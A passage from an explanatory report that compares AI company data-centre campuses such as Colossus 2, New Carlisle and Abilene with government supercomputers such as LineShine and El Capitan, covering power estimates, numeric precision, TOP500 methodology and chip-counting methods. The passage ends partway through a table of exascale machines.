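# Comparing AI Company Computing Clusters with Government Supercomputers

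## What company AI clusters and government supercomputers are

In late 2026 the fastest machine on the TOP500, the standard ranking of the world's supercomputers, drew about 42 megawatts of electricity, while the largest company AI campuses had capacity for about 1,000 megawatts or more. That machine, LineShine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, kept first place in the November list (TOP500, 2026). The two largest campuses are SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and Amazon's New Carlisle in Indiana, which the AI company Anthropic uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that sizes such sites from satellite images and permits, estimates their capacity at 1,246 and 1,037 megawatts respectively.

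A TOP500 power figure is the average draw during a test run, whereas Epoch AI's is the capacity available to the computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that, for machines with both figures, peak power was about 1.5 times the average. At that ratio, LineShine would peak at about 63 megawatts, and Colossus 2 would still have about 20 times as much power. The margin of error in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a factor of 1.4 for about four in five estimates, which is far too small to account for that gap.

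### Many chips on one job

A supercomputer is a large set of processors joined by a fast network so they can work on a single calculation. Summit, which the US Department of Energy opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in June 2018, had a typical design. According to WikiChip Fuse's *ORNL’s 200-petaFLOPS Summit Supercomputer Has Arrived, To Become World’s Fastest*, it had 256 racks of 18 servers, or nodes. Each node held two ordinary processors (CPUs) and six Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs).

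The GPUs are accelerators. A CPU quickly handles varied instructions one after another. An accelerator has many simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Summit's GPUs supplied about 96% of its peak speed. Unlike the other leading machines, LineShine has no accelerators and relies on about 45,000 CPUs with 304 cores each.

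Both kinds of system need a fast network because the parts of a job depend on one another. In a climate simulation, each chip might hold one patch of the atmosphere, and it needs the wind and pressure at the edges of the neighbouring patches before it can calculate the next few minutes of weather. When a company trains an AI model, groups of chips work through different examples and then have to pool their corrections before the next round. If the numbers arrive late, the chips sit idle. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the extreme case of a simple Ethernet network, where every message shares one wire, which strongly limits the machine's speed. Government and company systems share much of their technology. TOP500's *No. 1 from June 2018 until November 2019* records that Summit, a government supercomputer, used a double set of links from InfiniBand, a faster kind of network.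 Microsoft's Eagle, a company machine with Nvidia H100 GPUs, also runs on InfiniBand.

A company AI campus need not be one supercomputer. Epoch AI counts any group of nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometres, as a single data centre if they have AI chips and a common owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Training and inference use these chips differently. Training sets a model's weights, its internal numbers, by running through enormous quantities of examples, and a large run can use tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer people's requests. Each request needs only a few chips and is independent of the others, so a company can spread the work over as many buildings as it likes.

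A campus may do both and also run experiments. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that preceded those runs. They also cite reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, across several sites each. The size of a campus is therefore a poor guide to the size of any one job on it.

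### Operations per second, and how exact they are

The common measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers that a machine does per second. A petaflop machine does 10^15 and an exaflop machine does 10^18. Manufacturers calculate a machine's theoretical peak by multiplying its number of cores by the clock rate and by the operations each core can complete per clock tick. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks per second, so its listed peak of 2.736 exaflops implies 128 operations per core per tick.

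A FLOP/s figure alone does not show the precision of each operation. TOP500 counts only operations on 64-bit numbers, while AI companies count operations on 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. The same GPUs in Summit had a peak of 215.7 petaflops at 64-bit precision and 3.456 exaflops, sixteen times as much, at the lower precision used for AI. Comparing an AI company's exaflops with a laboratory's without checking the number format can therefore be off by a factor of sixteen or more.

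The 64-bit format, FP64, stores pi as 3.141592653589793, while a common 8-bit format stores it as 3.25. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) describes how the formats divide their bits. FP64 uses one for the sign, 11 for the scale of the number and 52 for its digits, and the 8-bit format uses one, four and three. With three bits for digits, the 8-bit format can only store values a quarter apart between 2 and 4, and 3.25 is the nearest to pi. The largest number it can store is 448. But 8-bit numbers take up an eighth of the memory and need much simpler circuits, so a chip can process far more of them per second.

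Low-precision arithmetic can make a simulation inaccurate. Nuclear, climate and materials codes advance a physical system through many small steps, each starting from the result of the last. For example, a cell of air at 288 kelvin (about 15 °C) might need to warm by a hundredth of a degree per step. In a 16-bit format, values near 288 are a quarter of a degree apart, so adding the hundredth and rounding gives 288 again. After a hundred steps, the cell should be a full degree warmer but is still at 288 kelvin. In the 64-bit format FP64, values near 288 are less than a ten-trillionth of a degree apart, which is fine enough to record the warming.

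Programmers can work around some of this with care, and 32 bits are enough for some purposes. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* attributes the preference for FP64 to the relative ease of getting robust and accurate results with it. *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, makes the stronger claim that some simulations absolutely need FP64, including those of weather, climate, materials and turbulent airflow. AMD (2026) also lists nuclear engineering, on a page that promotes its own FP64 chip.

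AI tolerates rounding errors better. A model's weights are statistical estimates, and a small error in one rarely changes the answer. Further training also corrects many of the errors. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, for which *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (2024) describes 16-bit numbers as the standard and the best balance of speed and accuracy. Pilz and colleagues trace a move from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and then partly to 8-bit, with 4-bit numbers in some inference. The corrections that training makes to a weight can be so small that rounding erases them, so developers commonly use low precision only for the most computationally demanding operations and keep a more exact copy of the weights.

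Chipmakers have designed for the AI market, sometimes sacrificing FP64 speed. One response is emulation, in which software represents each 64-bit number as a combination of several shorter ones and does the arithmetic on those. This takes more operations, but the short operations are so fast that emulation can still be worthwhile, as *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains, though the results do not match true 64-bit arithmetic bit for bit. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) goes further and argues that science should rely on such software instead of FP64 circuits. It acknowledges that someone still has to verify the error bounds on real scientific problems, since the usual tests use well-behaved artificial ones. If the method holds up, company AI chips will become more useful for simulation than their FP64 ratings suggest, but for now those ratings remain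 the safer guide.

### What the TOP500 ranks

The TOP500 list has appeared twice a year since 1993. It ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), which times a computer as it solves a large set of simultaneous linear equations. Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n cubed operations, and dividing that count by the time taken gives the speed. Ten million equations take roughly 6.7 × 10^20 operations, so a machine that solves them in five minutes runs at about 2.2 exaflops, close to LineShine's score of 2.198. Operators may choose the n that suits their machine best.

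TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires full 64-bit arithmetic. It rules out methods that solve the equations roughly at lower precision and then refine the answer, as well as software that emulates 64-bit arithmetic with integers. According to the same page, no single number can reflect a system's overall performance. The benchmark problem is very regular, and machines get closer to their peak performance on it than on most real work.

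HPL can be a very misleading measure of AI capacity. Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, have fairly close HPL scores of 561 and 442 petaflops. But at 8-bit precision, Pilz and colleagues put Eagle at 29 exaflops and Fugaku at 4.3, a nearly sevenfold difference. LineShine is also relatively weak at lower precision. It ranked only fourth in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) on HPL-MxP, a related test that allows lower precision, with 7.92 exaflops. That is 3.6 times its HPL speed, a modest gain consistent with a machine built from CPUs.

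The list is also incomplete because entry is voluntary. Cloud companies have little reason to take a machine off paying work for the test, or to let competitors know how large it is. Some companies enter anyway. Eagle is seventh on the list, and the Italian oil company Eni has two machines in the top ten, so the list includes both public and private systems. But only 27 new systems joined in November 2026, the fewest ever, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* attributes this to new hardware going to AI data centres that never enter the ranking.

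Analysts of AI hardware tend to use another unit, the H100-equivalent. A system's size in this unit is the number of Nvidia H100 chips, the leading AI accelerator of 2024, needed to match its peak speed, normally at 8-bit precision.

### When one ranking served both purposes

In 2019, the computer at the top of the TOP500 was also the most powerful known AI computer. Summit led the *November 2019* list with 148.6 petaflops on HPL, and it was the fastest AI system that Pilz and colleagues could find for that year, with a peak of 3.46 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision. A faster private system may have gone unreported, because their dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and probably covers government machines better than company ones.

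The Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Launches America’s New Top Supercomputer for Science* (2018) presented Summit as a tool for modelling and simulation that would also let researchers apply machine learning to health, physics and materials. Most of Summit's computing time was to go to research teams chosen by competition. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *ORNL and partners celebrate the world’s newest and smartest supercomputer* lists early projects on cancer surveillance, systems biology, materials and the physics of stars. One team had already run a genomics code at 1.88 × 10^18 operations per second, nine times the machine's 64-bit peak, by mixing precisions.

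In the early 2020s, companies began to train AI models they could sell, such as OpenAI's GPT-3. The success of those models drew investment, which paid for larger clusters and better models. Better models attracted more users, and serving them took still more chips. A company with millions of customers may build dozens of machines, while a laboratory needs a few for its researchers. From 2019 to March 2025, the speed of the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for those of governments and universities. By the end of that period, Colossus, the predecessor of Colossus 2, had 57 times Summit's 16-bit speed. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By contrast, the top ten of the TOP500 did not change between June and November 2026.

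With two kinds of machine, and no ranking that covers both, a sound comparison has to go through these steps:

1. Establish what a company site contains, and how much of it is already running.
2. Establish what the national laboratories have.
3. Measure the public compute programmes, the government schemes that give researchers, companies or agencies time on shared machines.
4. Convert the different chips and number formats to one unit.
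5. Allow for the difference between peak speed and useful work.
6. Add up the public and private totals without counting anything twice.

The report then covers what a government would have to spend and do to build at company scale, and how much computing power it could use without owning the machines. The answers to these policy questions affect what the gap implies for state capacity, meaning a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions.

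## How to establish what a company site contains

Companies seldom publish a full inventory of an AI campus, so outsiders have to piece one together from satellite images, permits, stock-market filings and executives' remarks. They first have to decide where the campus ends, because companies and analysts draw the boundary in different places.

### Where one site ends

Colossus 2 began in Memphis, but by the autumn of 2026 the name covered five sites, some across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) gives the number of accelerators planned for each: 330,000 at Macrohard, 220,000 at Macrohardrr, 220,000 at Minihard, and about 420,000 at Gun Range and Spam combined. A figure for "Colossus 2" may therefore refer to one building or to all five sites. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), does not plan to use all five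 for one job, and wants Gun Range for training and Spam for inference.

Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre, but applying this rule still requires judgement. In Abilene, Texas, the infrastructure company Crusoe built eight buildings for Stargate, a data-centre project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand there, and that Microsoft then joined with Crusoe to develop 900 megawatts (MW) next door. Epoch AI lists the two sites as separate data centres, although they are adjacent and Crusoe is involved in both. In New Albany, Ohio, it counts Meta's Prometheus as one data centre, although its weatherproof tents, rented space and ordinary buildings are spread along the whole length of a business park.

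Counting nearby sites as one can change the ranking. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed four Google sites in and around Omaha, Nebraska, each with between 80,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents. None came near the top of the list, but together they had about 510,000, as many as Abilene had at the time.

Even a regional boundary can be too narrow for training runs that span several campuses. Microsoft's Fairwater campuses near Atlanta and in Wisconsin belong to a project called Microsoft AI WAN (a wide-area network, which links distant places). Counted together, their 1.2 million H100-equivalents would exceed the capacity of any single campus except Colossus 2. But Epoch AI's analysts say training clusters that span campuses are uncommon, and the demonstrations so far have been smaller than the largest systems.

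The campus is the most practical unit for comparison with a government supercomputer, which normally stands in one hall. Anyone making the comparison should state the boundary they used.

### Owner, operator and user

One company may build a campus and perhaps run it, while another owns the chips and a third uses them for its models. Crusoe built the Abilene campus, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The data-centre company QTS built Fairwater Atlanta, where Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as likely users. Cloud companies often keep such arrangements secret, so the user's identity is usually the least certain detail.

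A site's users can also change while its hardware stays the same. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024 and still owns it. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic took the site's full capacity, more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic started using the site by June. The deal also made it possible to check earlier estimates based on Musk's disclosures, which had added up to 230,000 GPUs, within 5% of the number Anthropic announced.

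How companies rank depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. Anthropic owns none of the chips at New Carlisle or Colossus 1, but it is the only listed user of both sites, which together have about 1.09 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than OpenAI has at Abilene. Anthropic also shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor. A total that credited Colossus 1 to both SpaceXAI as owner and Anthropic as user would count the same chips twice.

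### From satellite images to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the procedure behind the most detailed public estimates of company sites. Epoch's analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and commercial databases, and sometimes by recognising a familiar building. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched Amazon's in Indiana.

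Free, low-resolution images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To see equipment, the analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its rows of cooling machinery outside or on the roof, its rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

Permits provide some information that the images cannot. Diesel generators pollute, so a company normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough backup to power the whole site, so the generators are a rough guide to its size. This is becoming less common at the largest AI sites, so analysts have to check the estimate against other evidence. Applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings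 and the name of the owner.

The next step relies on the fact that nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Equipment that removes 200 MW of heat therefore puts a limit on the electricity that the computers can use. From the specifications of several hundred cooling products, the analysts worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

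IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha had seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The formula's first two terms gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

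A second formula gives the power of the whole facility, including cooling and other building loads:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's power capacity to that of its computing equipment. When they lack specific evidence, the analysts use 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Company announcements may give either the facility's capacity or the computing equipment's, sometimes without saying which, and a reader who confuses the two can be off by 40%. Neither figure is the power a campus actually uses, which according to Epoch AI typically averages 60 to 80% of capacity.

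The cooling method doesn't work for New Carlisle, the second-largest site, because Amazon's standard buildings cool their servers with outside air and have no obvious fans to count. The estimate for that site relies instead on roofs, generators, permits and press reports.

### From chips to megawatts and back

Where the number and type of chips are public, there is a more trustworthy route:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

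Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the CPUs, memory and networking in its server. SpaceX's S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, described the first cluster at Colossus 2 as approximately 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as server power. Multiplying 210 MW by 1.14, to account for computing equipment outside the AI servers, gives 239 MW of IT power.

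For most sites nobody outside the company knows the chip count, and the calculation has to run in the other direction:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maker's rating for the chip alone, and the overheads again cover the rest of the server and the equipment around it. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, the analysts use a combined overhead of 1.74. A hall with 100 MW of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts would hold about 57,000 chips (100,000,000 ÷ 1,740). Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the total in H100-equivalents.

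This direction has an extra weakness, because the analysts often have to guess the type of chip. They base the guess on what the owner was buying, and assume that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For example, they assume that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mixture of Google's sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. A wrong guess can make the computing estimate badly wrong even when the power estimate is sound. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a revised assessment of which chips Huawei had in Wuhu, China. The site's estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 MW, but its estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents.

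Product names can also cause miscounts. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so a GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs but only 36 superchips. People in the industry who refer to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. In that case, a reader who takes them to be superchips will count twice as many GPUs as the site has.

### Checking the estimates at Abilene and Fairwater

The analysts had six figures for Abilene's electrical capacity, some from direct reports and others calculated with the cooling and chip formulas. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and the analysts chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. For eight buildings, the total is 1,176 MW, within a range of 1,112 to 1,520 MW.

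Crusoe had separately reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Dividing 147 by 103 gives 1.43, close to the default ratio of 1.4. The chip formula gives a similar figure for IT power. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 Blackwell GPUs (Nvidia's generation after the H100) per building, which would need about 109 MW at the server power implied by SpaceX's filing, about 1.9 kilowatts per chip. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings had been handed over to the customer. Those six have 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Crusoe and Oracle are partners in the project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but the cooling equipment suggests a similar size.

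It was harder to tell when the buildings had started operating. In April 2026, Epoch AI's analysts put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts (GW) of facility power, assuming that four buildings were running. Oracle then posted that 200 megawatts (MW) was operational, enough for only two buildings, and the analysts halved their figure to 0.3 GW. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete in satellite images in March, but such images cannot show whether the servers inside are switched on.

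Infrared cameras can help show which parts of a site are in use. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* uses video from a drone flight over Prometheus on 31 August 2026 to infer which of six tents were in use. The roof vents of four tents were bright with heat, and those of the other two were dark. At the power plant next door, turbines with about 69% of the plant's capacity were running, close to the two-thirds that four of the six tents would need. These two separate signs supported an estimate of 471 MW for the whole campus.

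The largest error the analysts describe came from Fairwater Wisconsin. They mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, because the two kinds of fan can look much alike from above. The formula then gave 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. In an evaporative tower, some of the water turns to vapour and carries off a great deal of heat; each fan at Omaha accounted for about 15 MW. At Fairwater the water stays in sealed pipes, and the fans only blow air past them. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 of these fans, each 20 feet (about 6 metres) across. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW, about a quarter of the mistaken figure.

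The usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so a site estimated at 1,000 MW has a range of about 710 to 1,400 MW. One site in five would fall outside its range. Judging by product specifications, the cooling formula could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its results have been 77 to 118% of the available reference values, but the analysts had adjusted the formula to fit those same values, which makes the comparison a weaker test of its accuracy.

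Errors of this size can change the companies' ranking. The estimates for Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle site differ by a factor of only 1.2, so it is quite possible that New Carlisle is larger.

### Claims and estimates at Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster and promised 1.5 GW in April. Hardwareluxx reported that about 550,000 GB200 and GB300 accelerators made up the first gigawatt. Two days later Epoch AI's analysts replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run that many chips at full power, even in winter, and would probably not reach 1 GW until May. ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026) put the installed cooling at 350 MW.

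A later SpaceX filing supports an even lower figure. The analysts match the first cluster listed in the filing, which has 110,000 processors, to the hardware on the site from October 2025 until at least mid-January. If they are right, Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power when Musk announced a gigawatt, and a fifth of the chips that the press reported. Musk may have meant facility power, which is usually 1.4 times IT power, but that would still have been only about 335 MW.

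A second cluster raised the estimate to 490 MW by 6 April, though Musk had promised 1.5 GW for that month. By 15 June the estimate was 946 MW, so the site reached about a gigawatt roughly five months after the announcement. The chips may have taken longer. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* reports that Musk said on 25 September that Colossus 2 had 550,000 GPUs in use.

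The 946 MW figure depends heavily on the company's filing, which lists three phases of 210, 220 and more than 400 MW of server power. These add up to 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946 MW. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power plant about 900 MW, which are both lower than 946 MW but close enough to make the filing credible.

Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November 2026 listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, second to New Carlisle. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised the figure to 1,246 MW, which put Colossus 2 first. Two readers who looked up the world's largest AI data centre a few weeks apart would therefore have found different answers, even if both copied the ranking correctly.

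The site then gained a connection to the public grid. Skidmore reports in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (2026) that Musk said this would provide almost a gigawatt of additional power. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the public utility that made the connection, did not confirm the amount or how much was available immediately. Skidmore adds that it is unclear how much of the company's capacity around Memphis is running and how much is installed but without power. Some of the grid supply may also replace existing power rather than run new computers, because SpaceX reportedly agreed in July to remove 69 gas turbines over the following year.

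*Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер станет в два раза мощнее* (2026) reports that on 6 December Musk forecast that the site's power would roughly double within 30 days, to about 2.5 GW. This fits the plan to fill all five sites by the end of the year. At the server power given in the filing for the newest chips, 1.19 million accelerators would need about 2.5 GW of IT power. But the forecast requires adding about 1.25 GW in one month, and Musk has also said that SpaceX is expanding by about 0.5 GW a month. In August the analysts expected 1,531 MW by early 2027, based on a plan with only three buildings, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as part of Colossus 2.

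Musk's promise of 1.5 GW by April 2026 was still unfulfilled at the end of November. For a comparison made in December 2026, 1,246 MW is a better figure than 2.5 GW, which is still only planned.

### The largest sites, operating and planned

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates as of the end of November 2026. The first five rows are the five largest operating sites by IT power. The last three are smaller or unfinished, and the table omits other sites that are larger than some of them. Each date is an estimate of when the site reached its current size.

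| Site | Owner of chips; user | Operating IT power | H100-equivalents | Reached | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI; SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | November 2026 | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| New Carlisle | Amazon; Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | October 2026 | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Abilene | Oracle; OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | November 2026 | 824 MW (complete) |
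| Prometheus | Meta; Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | November 2026 | 1,022 MW (2028) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft; probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | June 2026 | 636 MW (complete) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft; probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 MW | 446,000 | April 2026 | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI; Anthropic | 340 MW | 276,000 | November 2025 | 340 MW (complete) |
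| Hyperion | Meta; Meta | 0 | 0 | Not yet open | 1,632 MW (2028) |

Sites rank differently by power than by computing capacity. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Abilene's Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Even the operating column includes some inferred capacity. The last two buildings at New Carlisle are counted as running based on a rule of thumb that a building opens about five months after its roof is complete, plus four months for unfinished equipment. The last two at Abilene are counted because an earlier building took seven months to open from a similar stage. The most recent 205 MW at Prometheus is inferred from the scheduled dates for two power plants. Without these additions, the totals would be 910 MW at New Carlisle, 618 MW at Abilene and 471 MW at Prometheus.

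Announcements often don't distinguish between a site that has opened and one that is finished. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) reported that New Carlisle became "fully operational" in October 2025. The same article said that seven buildings were running, out of a planned 30 buildings and 2.2 GW. The estimate for those seven is 398 MW.

Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, had no operating capacity in November 2026. In July 2025, Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center* reported that Meta aimed for 2 GW there by 2030 and 5 GW later. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds that permits and grid filings support 1,632 MW of IT power in early 2028, but finds no concrete evidence so far that this site alone will reach 5 GW.

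Independent forecasts can be too early as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted in November 2025 when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. Applying the usual ratios to the current estimates shows roughly what happened:

- New Carlisle, forecast for January 2026, passed the mark in March.
- Colossus 2, forecast for February, passed it between early April and mid-June.
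- Abilene, forecast for July, passed it around the start of November.
- Fairwater Atlanta, a borderline case forecast for March, and Prometheus, forecast for May, were still below it at the end of November.

All five forecasts came from people watching the construction by satellite, and all five were optimistic. Forecasts of capacity planned more than a year ahead need an even wider margin, because companies also redesign sites. Microsoft replaced its original design for the second area of Fairwater Wisconsin with one for nine buildings, and the estimated completion date has moved from September 2027 to May 2028.

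### How fast the record moves

The record for computing capacity at a single site grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. To test how much errors in the data could affect this estimate, Epoch AI randomly altered the sizes and dates 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. In 90% of the results, the record grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 5.1 a year, doubling about every five to ten months.

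One set of figures behind that trend has since been revised. The June 2026 analysis put Prometheus at 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, a record at that date. The site's current profile lists only 419,000 for the same month, which would have left New Carlisle in the lead. The trend still holds, since Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026. That is nearly a 15-fold increase in almost 27 months, or one doubling every seven months.

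Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The growth rates differ because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. Colossus 1 has about 810 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Colossus 2 has about 1,180. A comparison by power therefore understates how quickly company sites are gaining speed. Comparing this month's government machine with a company figure from the spring may also miss half of the company's capacity.

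The record may not grow this fast every year. In June 2026 the analysts expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. They expected a campus that QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to help bring growth back to the trend then, followed by Hyperion. At the end of October they cut their projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

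## How to establish what national laboratories have

Government laboratories publish much of what outsiders must estimate about a company campus, including the chip type, the number of servers and the builder. The TOP500 entry is the place to start for most large machines. It gives speed and power in a standard form and usually contains enough information to calculate the number of chips.

### Reading a TOP500 entry

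El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is second on the list. TOP500 (2026) reports 11,340,000 cores, an Rmax of 1,809 petaflops, an Rpeak of 2,821 petaflops and a power draw of 29,685 kilowatts.

Rmax is the machine's score on HPL, the equation-solving test, and it determines the ranking. Rpeak is the theoretical 64-bit peak. El Capitan reached 64% of its peak and LineShine 80%, so LineShine is 22% faster by Rmax even though El Capitan is 3% faster by Rpeak. Companies nearly always announce peak speeds, so Rpeak is the fairer figure to compare with theirs, provided that both sides use the same number format.

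Anyone can check a score from the size of the test problem and the length of the run. Dongarra (2026) writes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that LineShine solved 37,647,359 equations. Solving them takes 3.56 × 10^22 operations, two-thirds of the cube of that number, and the run took 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives 2.198 exaflops, exactly the listed score. At eight bytes per number, the equations' coefficients fill 11.3 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory.

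The power column shows only average draw, so a machine's peak has to come from another source. Glenn K. Lockwood's *El Capitan* lists the machine's power draw as 30 MW during HPL and 34.8 MW at peak. That ratio of 1.16 is well below the average of 1.5 from Pilz and colleagues. LineShine would peak at 49 MW using El Capitan's ratio, compared with 63 MW using the average. A machine's own peak figure, where available, is therefore better than the general rule. Some entries, including the one for Microsoft's Eagle, list no power figure.

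### From cores to chips

The core count is a poor measure of size, because it adds together very different things. Each of LineShine's cores is a complete processor core that can run a program by itself. A "core" in an AMD or Nvidia GPU entry is a block of many small arithmetic circuits. But for a machine whose server design is public, the count reveals the number of chips:

Number of nodes = total cores ÷ (CPU cores per node + accelerator cores per node)

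Each node of Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has one 64-core CPU and four AMD MI250X accelerators with 220 cores each, for a total of 944 cores. Dividing the listed 9,066,176 cores by 944 gives 9,604 nodes, and so 38,416 accelerators. Pilz and colleagues used a similar calculation for their dataset and tested it on machines whose chip counts they already knew. The unit needs to be stated because each MI250X contains two GPU dies that software treats as separate GPUs, so some sources list twice as many for Frontier.

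Each of El Capitan's AMD MI300A chips combines 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU cores, so dividing the listed core total by 252 gives exactly 45,000 chips. Lockwood gives 44,544, and the number of nodes in Dongarra's comparison table implies 46,080. The three figures are within 4% of each other, close enough for any comparison with a company site. Such figures differ partly because an entry counts only the chips used in the test, and the laboratory may own more. Supercomp's *El Capitan*, a profile with the machine's original score, lists 11,039,616 cores, which is equivalent to 43,808 chips.

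Sometimes the missing part is much larger. The first TOP500 entry for Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, left out nearly half of the machine. It listed 4,742,808 cores (TOP500, 2023). Each Aurora node has two 52-core CPUs and six Intel GPUs with 128 cores each, or 872 cores, so the first test used 5,439 nodes. By the same calculation, the current entry covers 10,624 nodes.

The definition of a core can also change. Eagle was listed with 1,123,200 cores in November 2023 and is now listed with 2,073,600, but its listed speed is exactly the same. The older entry apparently counted 66 cores per H100, and the newer one counts 132. With eight H100s and 96 CPU cores per node, both entries give 1,800 nodes and 14,400 GPUs. Dividing the old total by the new number of cores per node gives 975 nodes and 7,800 GPUs, which is wrong even though it comes out to a whole number. The mistake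 shows up in the peak speed, because Eagle's 847 petaflops spread over 7,800 GPUs would be 109 teraflops (10^12 operations per second) each, while Nvidia rates the H100 at only 67 in 64-bit arithmetic.

### The five exascale machines

Five machines have reached an exaflop on HPL. The chip counts below come from the method above, and the power figures are averages over the test.

| Machine | Site | Main processors | HPL score | 64-bit peak | Power | Cost |
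|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | 45,360 LX2 CPUs | 2.198 exaflops | 2.736 exaflops | 42.2 MW | Not known |
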